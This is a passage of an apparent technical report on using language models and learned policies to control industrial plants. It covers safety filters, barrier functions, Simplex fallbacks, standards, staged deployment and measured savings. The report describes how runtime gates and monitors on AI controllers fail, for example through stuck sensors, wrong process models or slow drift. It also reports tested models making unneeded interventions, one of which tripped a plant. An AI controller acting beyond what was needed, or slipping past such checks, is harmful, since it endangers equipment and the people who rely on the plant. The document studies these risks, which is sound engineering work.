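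The models' advantage was in diagnosis. In the 15 runs where the basic controls tripped, Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort identified the cause every time, while the fixed rules identified it twice. That could matter a lot to an operator who has to arrange a repair. The scoring was generous, though, because a run counted as correct if the model named the right cause at any point, even if it later named a different one. Accuracy was lower when Alhazmi counted only the final diagnosis.

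Three of the 156 runs with a language model ended in a trip. In the first, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort mistook an imbalance in the reactants for a sticking valve. At high effort, in the same scenario with the same noise, it found the true cause and kept the plant running. One pair of runs doesn't show how much reasoning effort helps in general. In the second, GLM-5.2 intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and its changes drained a vessel until the plant tripped. In the third, GLM-5.2 made a correct diagnosis and then abandoned it.

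In 60 of the runs, the right response was to do nothing, but the models acted in 42 of them. Only one of those 42 ended in a trip, but in a real plant the unnecessary actions in the others might reduce production or wear equipment. In the runs where the basic controls tripped, Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort was also more cautious than the engineered controls, feeding about 19% less of one reactant.

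The model's choices depended heavily on the summary it received. At first, the summary listed the product grade and its target side by side but not the difference between them. With that summary, Claude Sonnet 5 took no action in any of the three runs of one scenario, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points from its target composition. When Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the error fell to 0.2 points. Engineers who build such a system would need to test the summary as carefully as they test the model.

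Alhazmi also removed the program that checked the proposals, and Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort still succeeded in all 39 runs. He argues that the results contradict the view that language models are too unpredictable to rely on in or above a safety-critical control loop, but 39 successes are too few to support that conclusion. Even if the runs were independent, having no failures in 39 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. The runs were also variations on only 13 scenarios, and he sampled each model's answers only once.

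The study covers one simulated process and includes no comparison with human operators, so it doesn't overturn the advice of CISA and its partner agencies against using language models for safety decisions. A harder test would use faults for which engineers have prepared no protective controls, because the supervisor would have to devise a response instead of selecting one.

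## Limiting what the model can do

Alhazmi's language model kept its simulated plant running even without the program that checked its proposals, but an owner can't count on it always doing so. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that testing and verification beforehand can't guarantee that a learned system will meet only the situations its designers expected. Some protection therefore has to work while the model runs, between the action it proposes and the equipment.

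### The checks between the model and the equipment

Suppose a model controls the flow into a storage tank whose level should stay below 80%. Its action would meet five checks, in this order:

| Check | Example on the tank | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range limit | Inflow must be between 0 and 100% of capacity | Absurd values, such as a negative flow after a unit error | Full inflow into a nearly full tank |
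| Rate limit | Inflow may change by 5 points a minute | Sudden jumps | A steady climb to full inflow in 20 minutes |
| Safety filter | Predicts the next level and cuts the inflow if the level would get too close to 80% | Actions that are harmful only in the tank's present state | Harm that its sensors, its process model or its list of limits misses |
| DCS checks and interlocks | Keep the pump off while its outlet valve is shut, and close the inlet at 85% | Known bad combinations, whoever commands them | Combinations that nobody programmed |
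| Safety instrumented system | Closes a separate valve at 90%, using its own sensor | Overflow | Poor product, wasted energy and wear, which never reach the threshold |

Range and rate limits need no model of the process, so engineers can test them completely. Engineers have to decide whether a limit should trim a bad value or reject it. Trimming is fine for a single setting but risky for settings that depend on each other. If a model raises the fuel and air to a burner and a limit trims only the air, the burner gets a fuel-rich mixture that the model did not propose. Rejecting the whole set avoids this. A rate limit can also slow down a necessary correction, so engineers often allow faster moves in the safe direction, such as closing the tank's inlet.

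The model needs a record of the action the plant actually carried out. If the DCS reduces an inflow from 60% to 40% but the log records 60%, the model will learn the wrong effect from the next level reading.

The safety instrumented system is the last check, and a learned model can make it less protective by causing it to be needed more often. Suppose the system fails once in every 100 times it has to act. If the old controls let the level reach 90% once in ten years, the tank would overflow about once in 1,000 years. If a model runs the tank fuller and the level reaches 90% every year, the tank would overflow about once in 100 years, even though nobody changed the shutdown logic. An owner therefore has to recheck the plant's risk assessment before letting a model operate closer to the limits.

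### A barrier around the tank limit

A safety filter could simply block any action that would take the level past 80%. But a tank at 79.9% and still filling quickly may already be beyond help. A control barrier function slows the approach instead. Engineers define a margin *h* that is positive when the plant is safe, here

h = 80 − level

and require every action to satisfy

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

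The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that one step may use up. Suppose the level is 74% and γ is 0.3. The margin is 6 points, so at least 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 points must remain after the next step, and the level may rise to 75.8% at most. If the model proposes an inflow that would raise the level by 3 points, the filter cuts the inflow until the rise is 1.8 points. A proposed rise of one point would pass unchanged. If the model keeps asking for 3 points, the filter allows less each time:

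| Step | Level | Margin | Largest rise allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.00% | 6.00 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 75.80% | 4.20 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 77.06% | 2.94 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 77.94% | 2.06 | 0.62 |

*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a short proof that this works. After *k* steps the margin is at least 0.7ᵏ × 6, which never falls below zero. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that a smaller γ keeps the plant further from its limit. With γ = 0.1 the first rise could be at most 0.6 points, whereas γ = 1 would let the level rise to 80% in one step.

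The filter in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) measures the state and passes the proposed action if it is safe. Otherwise it computes a replacement. Most barrier filters choose the safe action closest to the proposed one, so they interfere as little as possible at that moment. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) argues that this ignores the interventions the choice will require later. On the tank, a small cut made early might avoid a long series of larger ones.

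The proof also assumes that a permitted action always exists. If an upstream unit forces liquid into the tank faster than the outlet can drain it, no inflow setting satisfies the rule. A filter that predicts only one short step ahead may also fail to distinguish a good setting from a bad one when the effect is delayed. For example, a coolant valve changes the temperature of a reactor's jacket before it changes the reactor's. Engineers then have to use a version of the rule that covers several steps. They must also allow for the filter's own computing and communication delays, which keep a real filter from matching the ideal one (*Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, 2024).

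The closest safe action is easy to compute for one tank. For a nonlinear plant with many settings, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) states that finding it is generally a nonconvex problem, so a solver can get stuck on a poor answer. A filter therefore needs its own time limit and a default action to use if time runs out.

### Simplex and shielding

The Simplex architecture replaces the controller instead of adjusting its actions. It runs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify alongside a simple one that engineers have tested thoroughly. A decision module normally passes on the complex controller's output, but switches to the simple controller when the plant nears an unsafe state. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes Simplex as a design for process control in which engineers certify the simple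 controller and the decision module beforehand. If the complex controller is a learned policy, its errors don't make the plant unsafe as long as the module switches in time.

In *Certified Control* (2021), the recovery region is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the plant safe. Suppose the tank's level must stay below 80% and can rise by 4 points while the simple controller closes the inlet valve. That controller must then take over before the level reaches 76%. *Certified Control* gives the Boeing 777 as an example. A complex controller flies the aircraft, while a second one based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps it within the limits of that simpler design.

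The backup can be difficult to verify if it is an MPC controller or a neural network. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that verification with checks on the controllers' commands during operation. Their method prevented collisions among simulated F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks in control occasionally gave unsafe commands. Replacing verification with these checks makes the backup easier to choose, but safety then depends more on the checks and the process model they use.

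Shielding prevents the policy from taking forbidden actions. Engineers write rules such as "never open the drain while the tank is filling", and a program computes which actions could break a rule now or make a later violation unavoidable. The policy then chooses from the remaining actions, or the shield replaces a forbidden choice with an allowed one. Shielding suits valves and pumps that are either on or off, while a barrier function suits continuous settings such as flow rate.

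*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that can enforce a hard limit from those that only encourage a policy to respect it. It places shielding and safety layers in the first group and training penalties in the second. It also places barrier functions in the second group, because it reviews methods that change the learning process. A vendor that claims to use "barrier functions" could therefore mean either a term in the training reward or a filter on every live action, and only the filter can stop a bad action. Su and colleagues also caution that even the enforcing methods may fail on a real system that differs from the simulation.

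### Handing control to the fallback

When a check blocks an action, something else has to control the plant. Holding the last accepted setpoint is usually fine for a cycle or two. After that, the fallback controller should take over, because the conditions that made the setpoint acceptable will change.

A timeout covers the case where the model produces no output. If the model acts every five minutes, the plant might switch to the fallback after six minutes without a new action. The wait plus the time the fallback needs to correct the process must be shorter than the time until harm. Because a crashed program can leave its last value in memory, where it looks like a steady, valid setpoint, the timeout should check for evidence of a new calculation, such as a counter that increases every cycle.

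The change of controller can itself upset the process. Suppose the model has a valve 62% open while an idle PID controller watches the same temperature. The PID controller sees an error that it can't correct, so its integral term keeps growing, and its output may reach 100%. Switching it on would throw the valve fully open. Engineers prevent this by continually resetting the idle controller's integral term:

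integral term = actual valve position − proportional term

If the proportional term is 6, the integral term becomes 56 and the PID output starts at 62%. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. If the fallback's setpoint differs from the model's, the fallback should start from the current temperature and move gradually to its own setpoint.

Engineers need a smooth transfer from the model to the fallback for routine handovers, such as a lost network connection, and a fast one for approaching hazards. For example, if the model has opened a reactor's feed valve too far, the fallback should close it at once. After either kind of transfer, the plant shouldn't return to the model as soon as readings look normal, or control could switch back and forth every few minutes. A minimum waiting period or an operator's approval prevents that.

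A fallback controller becomes less reliable when it goes unused. A PID controller tuned two years ago may be too slow after a pump replacement, and a sensor that only the fallback uses can fail without affecting daily operation. Running on the fallback for a few hours each month, scheduled for quiet periods, would reveal such problems and provide up-to-date performance figures to compare with the model's.

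### Gating a language model on a distillation column

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, the paper described earlier that compared MPC with PID, also tested a language model with and without a safety filter. It is a July 2026 preprint by Christian Rosenthal, an independent researcher, and all its results come from one simulated column.

Every five minutes the language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposed target purities for the column's top and bottom products. Simple rules checked that both values were physically possible and in the right order, and sent bad proposals back for up to two revisions. A rate limiter smoothed the accepted targets, and a model predictive controller followed them. In the gated version, a safety filter first copied the column's current state and simulated the next 30 minutes under the proposed targets. It checked the result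 against nine constraints on purities, liquid levels, flows and equipment ranges. If the result violated any constraint, the filter substituted the last accepted target and recorded which constraint was violated and by how much.

Rosenthal compared PID alone, MPC alone, the language model without the gate, and the language model with it. Without the gate, the results depended heavily on the task. The table gives the error added up over each run, at the 95th percentile of runs across 16 operating points:

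| Task | MPC alone | Language model above MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the column to its targets from unusual conditions | 162.08 | 58.55 |
| Hold the targets during a disturbance | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The language model was better than MPC at returning the column to its targets but about ten times worse at keeping it there. A second language model was about two times worse than MPC at holding the targets. Most of its runs on returning the column to its targets failed, so the evidence for the advantage in the top row comes from only one language model.

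The gate checked 1,839 proposals in 200 runs and blocked 590 of them. In 318 cases it replaced a harmful target with the correct one. In another 221 it blocked the correct target and substituted the same value, which changed nothing. The other 51 blocks each ended a run because they came at the first step, before there was an accepted target to use instead.

One design mistake caused 534 of the 590 blocks. The column's target purity for the top product and the upper safety limit were both 0.99. When MPC corrected a disturbance, the purity settled up to 0.0006 above the limit, and the gate treated this as a violation. At the normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of every 12 proposals in three of the five scenarios, so the language model had no influence after the first step. The error in those scenarios was the same as or lower than without the gate, which means the gate helped mainly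 by removing the language model from the control loop.

The gate was weakest against slow drift. When the feed rose by 20% at one operating point, the ungated language model went wrong in six of ten runs. It treated the disturbed purity as its new target and followed the column away from the correct one. Each early step looked safe over 30 minutes, so the gate accepted it. The gate eventually stopped the drift and reduced the median error from 6.40 to 0.49, but the last accepted target had drifted too, so the column didn't return to its specification within the hour. Adding one clarifying instruction to the language model's prompt prevented the failure in all ten runs and cut the median error to 0.13. The instruction fixed this known fault better than the gate did, but the gate would also limit the damage from faults nobody has found yet.

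The gate also made its predictions with an exact copy of the simulated column, an advantage it could not have in a real plant. Its only error came from not knowing about future disturbances. Rosenthal points out that the gate's own simulation defined which proposals counted as unsafe, so its recorded detection rate of 100% only confirms that the logs are consistent.

### Certifying a policy before it runs

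A gate checks one action at a time. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) addresses the earlier decision of whether a trained policy should run at all. An owner first specifies the conditions the policy must handle, such as the amount of sensor noise, delay and drift. The method then searches a simulator for conditions near the border between success and failure, since these matter most to the decision. A small neural network uses the results to estimate the probability that the policy will fail.

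That estimate may be too low, so the method adds a correction *q*. To find it, the researchers used 500 other policies that they had already labelled 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. They set *q* so that, for about 90% of those policies, the estimate fell short of the label by no more than *q*. With a permitted failure probability of 5%, the rule is:

- deploy the policy if p + q ≤ 5%
- reject it if p > 5%
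- otherwise abstain, and leave the plant on PID or MPC

If *q* were two percentage points, the method would deploy a policy with an estimate of 2%, abstain at 4% and reject at 8%.

In simulations of a paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman plant, 4.4% of the policies the method deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The method reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies, compared with 79.8%. Its mathematical guarantee is looser, limiting the chance of deploying an unsafe policy to 10%, and only if the new policy resembles the 500 used for calibration. That assumption fails if an owner trains 50 policies and submits the one with the best score.

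The result also depends on describing the plant's conditions correctly. When the real conditions differed from the description by 10%, the share of unsafe deployments rose to 7.2%. At 30% it reached 19.4%, which regular recalibration reduced to 9.2%. Abstaining can also be unsafe. The share of unsafe deployments was 22.3% for PID and 11.2% for a cautious form of MPC. The fallback used that MPC with limits 15% tighter, but Jang and colleagues give no separate figure for it. An owner would do well to put the fallback through the same stress tests as the policy.

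### Correcting an action with a learned cost

Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, tried a softer approach than blocking. They simulated a polymer reactor that can overheat uncontrollably above about 365 K (92°C). Every half hour, a policy changed the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. They trained the policies on logs from randomly tuned PI controllers (PID without the derivative term).

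A second neural network estimated the cost of each action, meaning how far the temperature and polymer concentration would be from their targets. The researchers built it to be convex in the action. For any given state, the cost forms a bowl with no false low points, so moving downhill always leads towards the lowest cost. Before each action reached the reactor, the method moved it a small step downhill:

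corrected action = proposed action − step size × slope of the cost

The researchers scored each policy from 0, the worst PI run in the data, to 100, the best. A weak policy that imitated the logged controllers improved from 39.5 to 71.3 on average over three tasks. A strong policy trained with reinforcement learning barely changed, from 92.0 to 92.3. Its average score at start-up fell from 98.6 to 96.7, but its worst start-up score, which matters more for safety, rose from 72.7 to 81.1.

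The convex network predicted costs less accurately than an ordinary network (an average error of 2.20 versus 0.47), but its corrections worked better. The ordinary network's predictions hardly depended on the action, much like those of the first networks in the cooling trials.

The method that Durkin and colleagues call a safety layer does not enforce a limit on the reactor's temperature. Its learned cost measures distance from the targets, so a correction could move the reactor towards its targets faster while also moving it closer to 365 K. In the simulation, the corrected weak policy overshot more in the early part of its runs but stayed within safe bounds. The method is better suited to improving a policy's choices, with a separate filter applied afterwards to enforce the temperature limit.

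### Where the guarantees fail

A filter protects the plant only if its readings are right. Suppose the tank's level sensor sticks at 74%. The barrier rule allows a rise of 1.8 points at every step, because the margin always appears to be 6 points. The true level passes 80% at the fourth step, yet every log entry shows that the filter worked. Simplex has the same weakness if both controllers use the stuck sensor. In the standard design they receive the same data, according to *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018). Guarding against a stuck sensor requires a different measurement, such as a separate float switch or a running total of inflow minus outflow.

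A wrong process model is harder to notice. Suppose the filter's process model includes an outlet that drains one percentage point per step, but the real outlet is blocked. Each rise is one point larger than predicted. The level goes from 74% to 76.8%, 78.8% and then 80.1%, crossing the limit in three steps even though the filter cuts the inflow each time.

The usual remedy is to tighten the rule by the largest error engineers expect. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach, which keeps the plant safe as long as the error stays within the assumed bound. For the tank, the filter would subtract one point from every permitted rise, which would keep the level below 80% even with the blocked outlet. With a working outlet, however, the level could never settle above 76.7%, where the permitted rise reaches zero, so the owner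 would lose more than three points of usable tank.

A filter can enforce only the limits that someone has written down. An optimiser might save pumping energy by slowing the cooling water until sediment settles in the pipes, while every listed temperature stays within bounds. Experienced operators may have avoided low flows for years without recording why. Engineers can look for such habits by comparing the model's actions with several years of operating records and asking operators about any combination of settings that the records don't contain. Some of these combinations will be improvements, so engineers should not ban them automatically.

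Limits can also be so tight that the model adds nothing, as happened on the distillation column. A useful measure of this is the share of actions that the filter changes. If the filter changes nine proposals in ten, it is effectively running the plant, and a well-tuned MPC controller would be cheaper and easier to maintain. Rosenthal suggests keeping the operating target inside the safety limit by more than the normal overshoot. On his column, a purity target of 0.989 would leave enough room, though he hasn't tested the change.

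### What functional safety standards accept

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants. Neither prevents an owner from using a learned model in the ordinary controls. But IEC 61511 lets an owner claim only about a tenfold reduction in risk from those controls, however well they perform. If a hazard needs a larger reduction, the rest must come from elsewhere, usually a safety instrumented system.

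The standards are much more restrictive about learned components inside the safety system. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the three highest of its four safety levels. The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI used to design safety functions, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The report is guidance rather than requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out, so a supplier can't certify a product against it.

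The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess class I with existing safety standards. Class II doesn't fully fit those standards, but engineers can use other known methods to show that it is safe enough. For class III, no adequate methods are known. Most deep neural networks would have difficulty qualifying for class I, because the existing standards call for engineers to trace each piece of software back to a written requirement.

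The next edition of IEC 61508 is likely to use these classes. A draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, would cover class I directly, and class II only together with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. BSI's draft for the software part also mentions class III, so the wording may still change. TS 22440 is also unfinished. The *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* page from ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists the part with worked examples as a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026.

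For now, the arrangement with the clearest support uses a learned model in the ordinary controls and a conventional safety system to protect the plant whatever the model does. A supplier who puts a neural network inside the safety function has no finished international standard to follow and would have to convince an assessor case by case. The safety filters in this section fall between these two arrangements. An owner can freely use one to improve ordinary control, but would have to build and assess the filter, its sensors and its process model as parts of a safety system to claim that it reduces risk by a large amount.

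## Putting the system into service and measuring its effect

Owners give a model authority in stages to find out how the equipment will respond to it and whether the model is worth having. Limits and filters can stop many bad actions, but they can't show either of these things. Each stage risks a little more than the one before and provides evidence that the earlier ones couldn't.

### Five stages

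| Stage | Who changes the plant | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Nobody | The policy stays within limits during start-ups, disturbances and sensor faults, and does better than well-tuned conventional control |
| Silent running | The existing controls | On live data, the model returns valid actions on time, and experienced operators find none that would have caused trouble |
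| Advisory mode | An operator, who enters the values | The plant responds as the model predicted, and operators seldom have a good reason to reject its advice |
| Closed loop under watch | The model, with staff ready to take over | Weeks of stable operation, successful practice handovers to the fallback controller, and a measured benefit |
| Routine use | The model, under ordinary supervision | The benefit continues, and any major change sends the model back to an earlier stage |

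A simulator is the only safe place to test how a policy handles a failed pump or a runaway reaction. However, the policy can learn to exploit errors in the simulator. If the simulated valve moves smoothly, the policy may rely on tiny adjustments that a real, slightly sticky valve won't make. Varying the simulator's friction, delays and sensor noise during training makes this less likely.

In silent running, the model receives live data but its actions go only to a log. This reveals late readings, wrong units and proposals that the safety filter would have blocked, but not what effect the actions would have had. Suppose the model proposes water at 43°F while the existing controls hold it at 45°F. Five minutes later the water is still at 45°F, so the model proposes 43°F again. The logged proposals look steady, even if they would have swung back and forth once the model's actions changed the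 readings.

Advisory mode is the first test of the model's actions on the real plant. But if operators reject the fifth of the recommendations that look worst, the results cover only the other four-fifths, whereas in closed loop the system would carry out all of them. Engineers should therefore record each rejection with its reason and try the rejected actions in the simulator.

Closed-loop control can start with a few machines, a narrow range of settings or the hours when engineers are on site. If they later replace a sensor, modify a pump or install a new version of the model, they should take the system back at least as far as silent running. Doing this after every update isn't practical for a model that is retrained daily, like the cooling algorithm BCOOLER, so its developers relied on the automated tests described earlier.

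### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, took a learned policy from a simulator to routine use at its Yokkaichi plant. The plant produces butadiene, a raw material for the rubber, by distilling it from substances with similar boiling points. On one column, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which reduced the steam needed. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

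The plant had tried to automate the valves with its DCS and with advanced process control, in which a predictive model sets targets for PID loops, but neither worked well enough. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the company had deliberately looked for a process that conventional control could not run well enough, and did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked. He spoke at a 2026 conference run by Yokogawa, which supplied the controls and the learned policy and also sponsored Control Global's coverage.

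The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. It used Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed in 2018. FKDPP splits the policy into parts that handle different actuators, and during training it keeps each new version close to the previous one. Yokogawa had already tried it on a training rig with three water tanks and on a simulation of an entire chemical plant (Yokogawa, 2022).

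Engineers built a simulator of the column to train the policy. They then compared the policy with past operating records, paying attention to what it would have done when problems occurred. They also ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. If the engineers couldn't explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit, they went back to training.

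For the next six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The policy recommended valve settings rather than targets for a PID loop, so when it took over, it would control the valves directly.

The policy took control on 17 January 2022 and ran the column for 35 days. Written rules limited its actions, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed on, and operators could switch back to ordinary DCS control. According to Sakura, nobody took over manually and the column made no off-specification product.

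The operators were less comfortable than that record suggests. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators telephoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff member doesn't say how he answered, but the run continued. The good product is evidence that stopping was unnecessary, but the absence of takeovers is weaker evidence of trust, because some operators evidently felt they needed permission to use the switch. A trial should count requests to stop as well as actual stops.

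After a maintenance shutdown, the policy returned to service in April 2022 and ran for almost a year while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it. By 2026, according to Sakura, it had been in use for more than four years without problems caused by the model. The version staff described keeps the level within 5% of its target, and they hope to reduce that margin to 2%.

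The sources don make clear how much of this four-year record belongs to a single version. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant. Yokogawa's later account describes a new, more stable version starting after the shutdown. These could both be true if they refer to different changes, but an owner assessing the record would need a list of versions and dates.

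The companies also claim that the policy cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote in their announcement, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure may not apply to all the steam the column uses. The companies don't explain in the announcement how they allowed for weather or production rate. Manual control is a reasonable baseline because it was the real alternative at this column, but the result doesn't show how the policy would compare with a good MPC controller elsewhere.

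### Several agents at a gas plant

Yokogawa has since installed FKDPP at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learned policies control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Such units wash the gas with a chemical called an amine, then use steam to drive the acid gases out so the amine can be reused.

According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, Yokogawa first trained and tested the policies in a detailed simulator, then introduced them one part of the unit at a time, and finally integrated them with the plant's DCS, leaving the safety and interlock functions intact. Introducing policies in stages limits the damage from a bad one, but it can also hide interactions between them. Two policies that each work well alone may disturb each other when both are running, so the complete set also needs a period of monitoring.

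Preliminary results show 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, but Engineer Live gives no baseline or trial length. The article also says FKDPP can adapt to situations outside its training. The project began by building a simulator, which is a model of the plant, although the article says FKDPP needs no predefined model. Buyers should therefore expect to pay for a simulator and should ask how well it matched the real unit.

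### Alternating days in two cooling plants

The tests of BCOOLER had a much stronger design. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between BCOOLER and the existing rule-based controller for three months at each of the two sites, so both controllers faced similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays. They excluded data from the first two hours after each handover, because the plant was still responding to the previous controller's actions.

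They also sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the two controllers only within the same group. The final figure was an average of the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. An invented example shows why this matters:

| Conditions | Old rules | Model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, low load | 300 kW for 40 hours | 270 kW for 60 hours | 10% |
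| Hot, high load | 600 kW for 60 hours | 576 kW for 40 hours | 4% |
| All hours together | 480 kW on average | 392 kW on average | 18% |

The model appears to save 18% because it ran in milder weather. Each kind of weather accounts for half of the 200 hours, so weighting the two equally gives a saving of 7%.

BCOOLER saved about 9% of the cooling plant's energy at one site and 13% at the other, and it broke the limits on readings about as often as the old rules did. Engineers had retuned the old rules while preparing the sites, which made the comparison somewhat tougher than usual. The tests took place between the hot and cold seasons, and the savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. When the chillers and towers are close to full capacity, there are fewer choices to improve, so savings should be smaller at a site that is hot all year.

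The savings grew during the trial, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the growth came from the additional data BCOOLER was gathering, their fixes to software faults, or the autumn weather, which left more room for savings.

Many of the practical difficulties came from the data. The researchers had no accurate simulator and less than a year of records, but the facility managers expected the model to match the old rules within a few weeks. Some sensors were stuck or gave physically impossible values, and others used different units from their limits. The plant kept changing as dirt built up in the heat exchangers, cleaning restored their efficiency and technicians recalibrated sensors. In cold weather, the plant could also switch to "free cooling", which uses outside air instead of the chillers' compressors and has different settings and limits. A checklist of data faults from the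 first site made the second site much quicker to prepare.

### Two server rooms in China

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also did without a simulator and trained a policy entirely on 15 to 20 months of logs from two server rooms in a commercial data centre. Every five minutes, the policy chose a fan speed and cold-water valve setting for each unit that blows cool air towards the servers. To avoid sudden changes, the system sent each unit the average of the last five outputs.

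At first, the data centre's operator let the researchers control only four units in each room. After good results, they moved to six, and then to all ten or eleven. The policy ran for over 2,000 hours during 2024, with no reported breach of the temperature limits.

The researchers report savings of 14–21%. They divided the energy used by the air-cooling units by the energy used by the servers, which corrects for much of the effect of server load. The 21% figure comes from a room where this ratio fell from 4.32% under PID control to 3.40% under the policy. However, the PID measurement covers seven and a half hours on one day in May, while the policy measurement covers 24 hours in November. Filters, equipment and the temperature of the incoming water could all have changed in those six months. The ratio also fell clearly when the policy took over from PID control in November, which supports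 the direction of the result.

The longest comparison covered four units in the other room. The policy ran them for 14 days from 17 June, and PID controllers ran them for 14 days from 2 July. The units used less energy under the policy at every level of server load. However, each controller ran for only one block of days, so anything else that changed at the start of July would look like an effect of the policy.

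The energy figures also leave out the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water. The policy generally slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly wider, so it could have moved some of the work to that equipment. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the speed of the chilled-water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water. This is reassuring, but metering the chillers' electricity would have been a better test.

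### Google's 40% and what followed

The best-known figure in this field comes from *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016). They described a test in which neural networks recommended settings at a live Google data centre. They published a graph of one "typical day", with the recommendations switched on and later off, and promised a fuller publication.

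The 40% applied to cooling energy. Evans and Gao also reported a 15% reduction in the overhead part of power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a building's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.12, the overhead is 0.12. Cutting that by 15% lowers the PUE to about 1.10 and saves about 1.6% of the building's total energy.

Later accounts have made the result sound larger. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the 40% as achieved across Google's global fleet, and the 15% as an improvement in PUE itself. In the example above, a 15% reduction would give a PUE of 0.95, which is impossible because the building would be using less energy than the computers inside it.

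In 2018 Google moved from AI recommendations to direct AI control of data centre cooling. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* explains that operators had learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load over more machines, but found that carrying them out took too much effort. The new system checked its actions against the operators' limits, and the local controls checked them again on arrival. Operators could leave AI control at any time. After a few months the average energy saving was about 30%. DeepMind had deliberately restricted the system to a narrower operating range, knowing this would limit the savings.

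Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, note that the 40% claim later drew criticism because it lacked peer review and others couldn't reproduce it. They contrast it with a Google trial that they consider rigorously documented, which cut cooling costs by 17.9%. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes that trial, in which a controller learned a simple linear model of a server floor and, after only a few hours of exploration, used it to regulate temperature and airflow through model-predictive control. The two projects controlled different equipment, so the lower figure doesn't disprove the higher one.

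Meta has used a learned policy since 2021 to set the airflow in some of its data centres. It trained the policy in a physics-based simulator, starting from historical conditions, so that training could also cover situations the buildings had never experienced. Meta reports that in one pilot region the supply fans used 20% less energy and water use fell by 4%, averaged over various weather conditions. A fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so cutting the airflow by about 7% would save 20% of the energy.

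### Judging a claimed saving

These percentages are not comparable, because each is a share of something different.

| System | Claimed saving | Share of what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS column | 40% | Steam used to maintain the level | Manual control |
| Fadhili | 10–15% | Amine and steam in one unit | Not stated |
| BCOOLER | 9% and 13% | Energy of the whole cooling plant | Retuned rules |
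| Chinese server rooms | 14–21% | Energy of the air-cooling units | PID |
| Google, 2018 | About 30% | Cooling energy | Not stated |
| Meta | 20% | Energy of the supply fans | Original building controls |

Owners usually find it more useful to know the kilowatt-hours saved across the whole site, after subtracting any extra used by equipment that had to work harder. The measurement should also include water, since a cooling system can sometimes save electricity by evaporating more water. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, found that none of 28 studies of control methods accounted for water. Only five of the studies used real equipment, and 18 relied entirely on simulation or recorded data. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so these counts are approximate.

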